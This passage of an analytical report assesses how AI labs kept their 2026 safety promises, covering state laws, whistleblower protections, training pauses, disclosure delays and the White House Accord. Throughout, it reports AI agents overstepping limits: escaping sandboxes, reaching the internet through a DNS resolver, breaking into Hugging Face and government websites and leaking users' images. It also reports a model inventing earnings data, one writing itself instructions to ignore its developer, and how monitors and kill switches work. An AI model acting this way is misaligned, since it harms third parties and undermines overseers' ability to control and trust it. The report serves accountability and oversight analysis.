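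In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would not deter the insincere lab even if it were certain to get caught, because it would pay $21 million in all and gain $100 million from being believed. Any deterrence from these laws must therefore come from other consequences, such as customers leaving, investors worrying or victims suing once a violation becomes public.

Lawsuits could give even voluntary standards legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts can find a company negligent for failing to follow reasonable practice, even if its whole industry behaves the same way. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and decided that the owner should have had one. If monitoring became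 a recognised standard, a lab that neglected it would be easier to sue after an accident.

That pressure comes late, and only if the victim has noticed the break-in, which at least two of Anthropic's victims had not. A victim also has to show that the lab's negligence caused a loss, which could be difficult when most of the evidence is on the lab's servers. SB 315 doesn't help such victims directly, because private parties can't sue under it, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

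Congress could end these state duties before the first mandatory Illinois audit by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would replace them with federal audits and larger fines.

### Employees as a means of detection

Employees see how a lab behaves every day, while auditors may come only once a year. At Peach Bottom, contract engineers alerted the NRC. Whistleblowers can also notice things no auditor was asked to look for.

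When several people know about a broken promise, even a small chance that each will report it can make detection much more likely. Suppose ten people know that a lab has broken a promise, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is roughly the turning point in the earlier example. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would be about 65%.

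Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. They share managers and lawyers, often own company stock, and may stay silent when they see colleagues do so. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, yet the DMV learned of it from another agency.

SB 53 bans labs from retaliating against employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A lab that breaks its own framework violates the law, so employees can report that too. If a worker sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

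Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports with directors every quarter. An executive accused in a report is excluded from this quarterly sharing. OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the agents' message board through such a channel before July 2026.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors like those at Peach Bottom may not qualify, and the special protections don't mention reports to journalists. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has its own protections and confidential channels.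 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features.

Whistleblowers also need a clear rule to compare the lab's conduct with. An OpenAI engineer could tell if a team broke the rule that it must pause a run unless it can establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The engineer would find it much harder to tell if OpenAI broke its promise to seek "stronger evidence of aligned behavior". OpenAI announced the pause rule in a blog post. If it also put the rule in the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the rule would be illegal, and employees covered by the law could report a breach with legal protection.

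## How have the labs' 2026 promises held up so far?

OpenAI has kept several of its promises that were specific enough to check, but it appears to have broken its new pause rule within five weeks of announcing it. Anthropic has published unflattering reviews of its own models, but it took two months to detect and report one of its incidents. Google and Meta have a much shorter public record. All four companies have accepted deadlines under the White House Accord, the first on 31 December 2026.

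### How well companies kept their earlier promises

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero.

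A year after OpenAI came top, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2023 promises on testing covered models that companies were preparing to release, but the break-in happened during an internal test. A company can therefore score well on its promises and still be unprepared for a danger that those promises don't cover.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features these frameworks share. In a progress update before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework as evidence that it was keeping its word.

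The promise to halt is the hardest of these to keep because a lab that halts could lose its lead. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to halt when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

### When does a pause end?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a critical model's risks during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard, but it had not published that standard. The rule is close to circular, since OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough to continue.

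The two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August had the same weakness. It was already over when the public heard of it, and it covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Critics objected that the company had not published the criteria for ending the pause. OpenAI wrote that it had used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring, but it didn't name any result it had to reach before training resumed, so outsiders couldn't tell why two weeks were enough.

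The pause was also only part of a wider slowdown. Some training of Astra went ahead under the strictest security rules, but a significant number of other jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment". That delay may have cost more than the pause, although outsiders can't estimate either cost.

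OpenAI had made a similar judgement earlier in the summer. On 20 July it disclosed that an internal model built for long tasks had got around its sandbox. The company had stopped staff from using the model, then restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure. It had tested its new safeguards by replaying cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But it had not set a pass mark in advance, so it could have called almost any improvement good enough.

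The second pause began after another escape. On 20 September an agent working on a search task found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since it announced its new safeguards in August. He concludes that those safeguards were insufficient.

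This time OpenAI announced the pause while it was still in force and set conditions for ending it. The company would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). These conditions are clearer than anything it published in August, but they still include no pass mark.

The pause lasted until 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, reports that the company's red-teaming agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, discovered new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results suggest that the red-teaming was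 serious, because an exercise done for show probably wouldn't have found so many weaknesses.

OpenAI also proposed a stricter condition for future training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

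The restart three days later was an obvious first test of this proposal. Outsiders would need to see the documentation for that run to judge whether OpenAI followed its own advice.

### The first test of the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August rules were specific enough to compare with what happened on 20 September. They required staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was a false alarm.

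The monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news site's detailed summary of OpenAI's later safety document. But the job ran for another two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious category, as unauthorised internet access presumably should be, OpenAI missed its own limit by roughly two hours.

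Staff may have tried to stop the job sooner, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. If so, the problem differs from the one in June, when staff understood the alert and chose to let the run continue. A rule about when to pause can fix the June problem but not a faulty kill switch.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. It cuts off the computing service that produces the output, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into each program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

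The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. If an agent escaped, a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff took the full half hour to decide, the agent would be active for about 46 minutes. The new system's 35 seconds would be less than one of those minutes. That would be a large improvement on September, but only if staff decided on time.

OpenAI now responds to some escapes without waiting for a person to decide. If a monitor detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job. This is probably the most useful change OpenAI has made since the summer, because it addresses both the human error in June and the slow response in September. An outside evaluator could test it by staging an escape without warning.

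### OpenAI's November rules

OpenAI brought these measures together on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

The company relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It runs each job in a sandbox, uses a virtual machine to separate the sandbox from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Its own strongest models keep attacking these barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now considers offline training the responsible way to develop frontier models. If other labs adopted that view, it would partly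 supply the standard for test environments that the August and September proposals lacked.

Isolation matters less once staff start using a model for their work, because it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this internal use as a major change in risk and requires alignment tests beforehand, including replays of past coding sessions. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

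That second requirement could conflict with the company's wish to release more capable models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its documentation describes as harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers. The release broke no stated limit because OpenAI hadn't said when a model would be too hard to monitor to release safely.

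The reviews are also internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject the group's advice. Review by people who understand the models is useful, but it can't give outsiders independent evidence that a model is ready.

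OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are harder to reverse, because the company can't drop them by publishing a new version of its own policy. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general secured when they let OpenAI restructure. The group thinks the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. But the concessions are very general, and it would be difficult to prove that a director had put profit before the mission in a particular case.

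### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed late

After the August report on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In another, an unreleased Astra model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Models had also uploaded files to public websites several times.

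More serious cases came out in September. By 26 September, Kahn reports, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents since the one at Hugging Face, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The Australian case involved a website of the health insurance scheme Medicare and became public on 23 September. Every incident OpenAI had disclosed before 25 September dated from 20 July or earlier, so Australians learned of this one at least two months after it happened.

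OpenAI did not always disclose incidents on its own initiative. Koch writes that the company kept an attack on a German-language wiki quiet for weeks, until outside investigators discovered it. Koch also cites a congressman's complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Altman replied to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

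Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, defended the company by telling Fried and Sabin that no industry framework had explicit standards for disclosure. Chen said OpenAI was publishing voluntarily in the hope of informing shared standards. That explains why the company broke no disclosure standard, but it could still have told people sooner.

OpenAI now promises to report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Any employee can nominate an incident, and someone who is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI says it also looks for incidents itself. The six-day limit is longer than the 72 hours that New York will require for critical incidents, but it also covers less serious misbehaviour.

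OpenAI appears to have met the new deadline the first time it applied. The agent escaped on Sunday 20 September, and the company published a technical report five business days later, on Friday 25 September. This is the best evidence so far that it has changed how it discloses incidents.

OpenAI's deadlines generally don't cover complex incidents involving third parties, which matter most to people outside the company. OpenAI will handle these on a slower track with no similar limit. An attack on another company or a government website would often qualify. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

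Outsiders also can't tell whether the list is complete. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about it by the time his article appeared.

### Warnings from employees

The New York Times reported that earlier warnings from OpenAI employees had gone unheeded. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face is consistent with at least part of that account, since an OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble in May.

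Chen placed the emphasis differently, attributing the incidents to a combination of inadequate security controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. Both explanations may be partly true. But if employees had warned the company about a particular danger, rapid progress would be a weaker excuse for not dealing with it.

Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists outside OpenAI thought basic cyber controls could have prevented a good number of the incidents. OpenAI could have closed an unnecessary route to the internet without predicting how clever its models would become.

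### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, two days after the Accord was signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers agree that the dismissals happened but disagree about almost everything else.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI dismissed them | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out | They had put safety before the company's near-term interests |
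| How they handled information | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | They didn't believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders |
| Korbak's contact with METR | No public details about him individually | OpenAI told him the way he communicated with METR was the reason, though talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni's contact with outside groups | No public details about him individually | He removed sensitive details before sharing material for a joint commitment between labs |
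| Wang's access to an executive's email | No public details about her individually | She opened it by accident because of an IT error and reported it within minutes |

Most of these details come from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Koch. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little about individual employees, including their privacy. But it has asked the public to accept a serious accusation without publishing evidence, while the researchers have described specific events that the company could confirm or deny.

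Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can share information in good faith with an evaluator the company invited and still break a rule about how to share it. The important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone for an equally serious breach unrelated to safety. Answering it would require the company's policy, its investigation file and a comparison with similar cases, all of which an independent reviewer could examine in confidence.

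The dispute affects how much outsiders can learn from evaluators. METR could investigate Hugging Face properly only if OpenAI's staff answered its questions. ABC News reports that the researchers feared the dismissals had damaged a culture of open disagreement about safety. If other employees also come to see open disagreement as risky, even an evaluator working inside the company may hear very little. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman had called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea".

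SB 53 may not help much in a case like this, because its whistleblower protections don't name evaluators such as METR as recipients of disclosures. Labs that want evaluators to be effective could list what staff may share with them and promise not to punish anyone who follows the list.

### Anthropic's incident reviews

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That position is reasonable if everyone knows what would count as a safeguard failing. Otherwise, Anthropic can continue after each incident by deciding that the failure wasn't serious enough.

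In September Anthropic judged its models' intrusions more harshly than it had in July, and in October it reported further unintended actions by Claude. Publishing the harsher judgement is a sign of honesty, but it also shows that the company's first judgement was too generous, at the time when it had most reason to reassure people.

Anthropic responded to the October findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The promise is clear, and it somewhat limits the company's own work, because Anthropic can't test how a model behaves on the real internet during the suspension. But outsiders can't check whether every team has complied, and Anthropic can lift the suspension whenever it chooses. The decision to restore access would be easier to judge if Anthropic published a condition for it, and the same was true of OpenAI's pauses.

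The company has been much quicker to report some incidents than others. In July it took no more than three days to tell the victims it could reach, but it took two months to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised the delay. One false tip would hardly qualify as a critical incident under state law, but a prompt message would have been simple to send and useful to the people who had to deal with it.

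Anthropic's most important promise is Amodei's commitment to embed outside evaluators. It will become convincing when the evaluators publish something Anthropic would have preferred to leave out, or confirm in detail that they found no such thing. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that Anthropic's staff must also be able to talk to the evaluators without fear for their jobs.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have said much less about their incidents, so there is less to test. Their brief admissions don't show whether similar events happened in their earlier tests. Anthropic searched its own records to try to find that out about its tests.

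Google and Meta aren't necessarily safer than OpenAI just because they have fewer known incidents. OpenAI reported dozens after it started looking. Google and Meta could make the comparison fairer by publishing how many past tests they searched, what they searched for and how many intrusions they found.

Google has also helped plan SAFA, whose founders expect to leave Meta out of its first assessments. The Accord may therefore matter more for Meta, because it is the main commitment to outside checks that Meta shares with the other labs.

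### Deadlines under the White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the Accord on 29 September. Its four commitments concern an internal safety team, an outside auditor or evaluator, technical safety controls, and an independent board committee to review compliance. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the Accord sets no legal penalty for breaking them. For now, a company that breaks them mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with the White House.

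The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each company should have formed its safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

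The Accord's signatories made progress by setting dates. They agreed on them in about nine weeks, whereas Responsible Care took seven years to give chemical companies a deadline for adopting its codes. In January, anyone will be able to ask which companies have hired an auditor.

The content of the promises is much less certain. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive no findings for a year. It could also limit what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The contract's scope will therefore be more informative than its signing date.

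The commitments due in January leave similar room for interpretation. Each company can write its own minimum standards, so six companies could all comply while requiring very different things. On board reviews, the companies commit only to "aim to hold" a meeting, so a company could keep that commitment without holding one. If the companies published their standards and the committees' conclusions, outsiders could compare them and see which companies required the least of themselves.

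An audit under the Accord could still be valuable because Illinois won't require one until 2028. Even a narrow review in early 2027 might reveal problems that a lab has overlooked. But the review would be strong evidence about the lab only if the auditor had enough access to find problems and the freedom to publish them. Unless the White House sets further terms, the companies that hire the auditors will decide how much access to give them and what they can publish.

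### The record against the six tests

This table covers the position in early December 2026. The Accord has its own column because its terms apply equally to all six signatories.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and open to outside checks | Partly: exact times for alerts, stops and some disclosures, but vague on alignment | Partly: a clear suspension of internet access, which outsiders can't observe | Cannot yet be judged | Partly: clear dates, unclear contents |
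| Criteria published before the decision | No for the August pause; partly for the September one | Unclear what would count as its safeguards failing | Cannot yet be judged | Not yet: internal standards due by 31 January |
| A cost that is hard to fake | Probably: two pauses and heavy spending on monitoring, by its own account | Some: limits on its own evaluations | Cannot yet be judged | Little so far |
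| Verification by someone the lab doesn't choose or pay | No: it set the dates that METR and Redwood examined | Cannot yet be judged: depends on the embedded evaluators | Cannot yet be judged | No: each company hires its own auditor |
| A penalty for breaking the promise | Only where state law or its agreements with attorneys general apply | Only where state law applies | Only where state law applies | None |
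| No quiet reversal | Partly: concessions to two states, but it can change most of its rules itself | No: it can lift the suspension itself | Cannot yet be judged | Cannot yet be judged |
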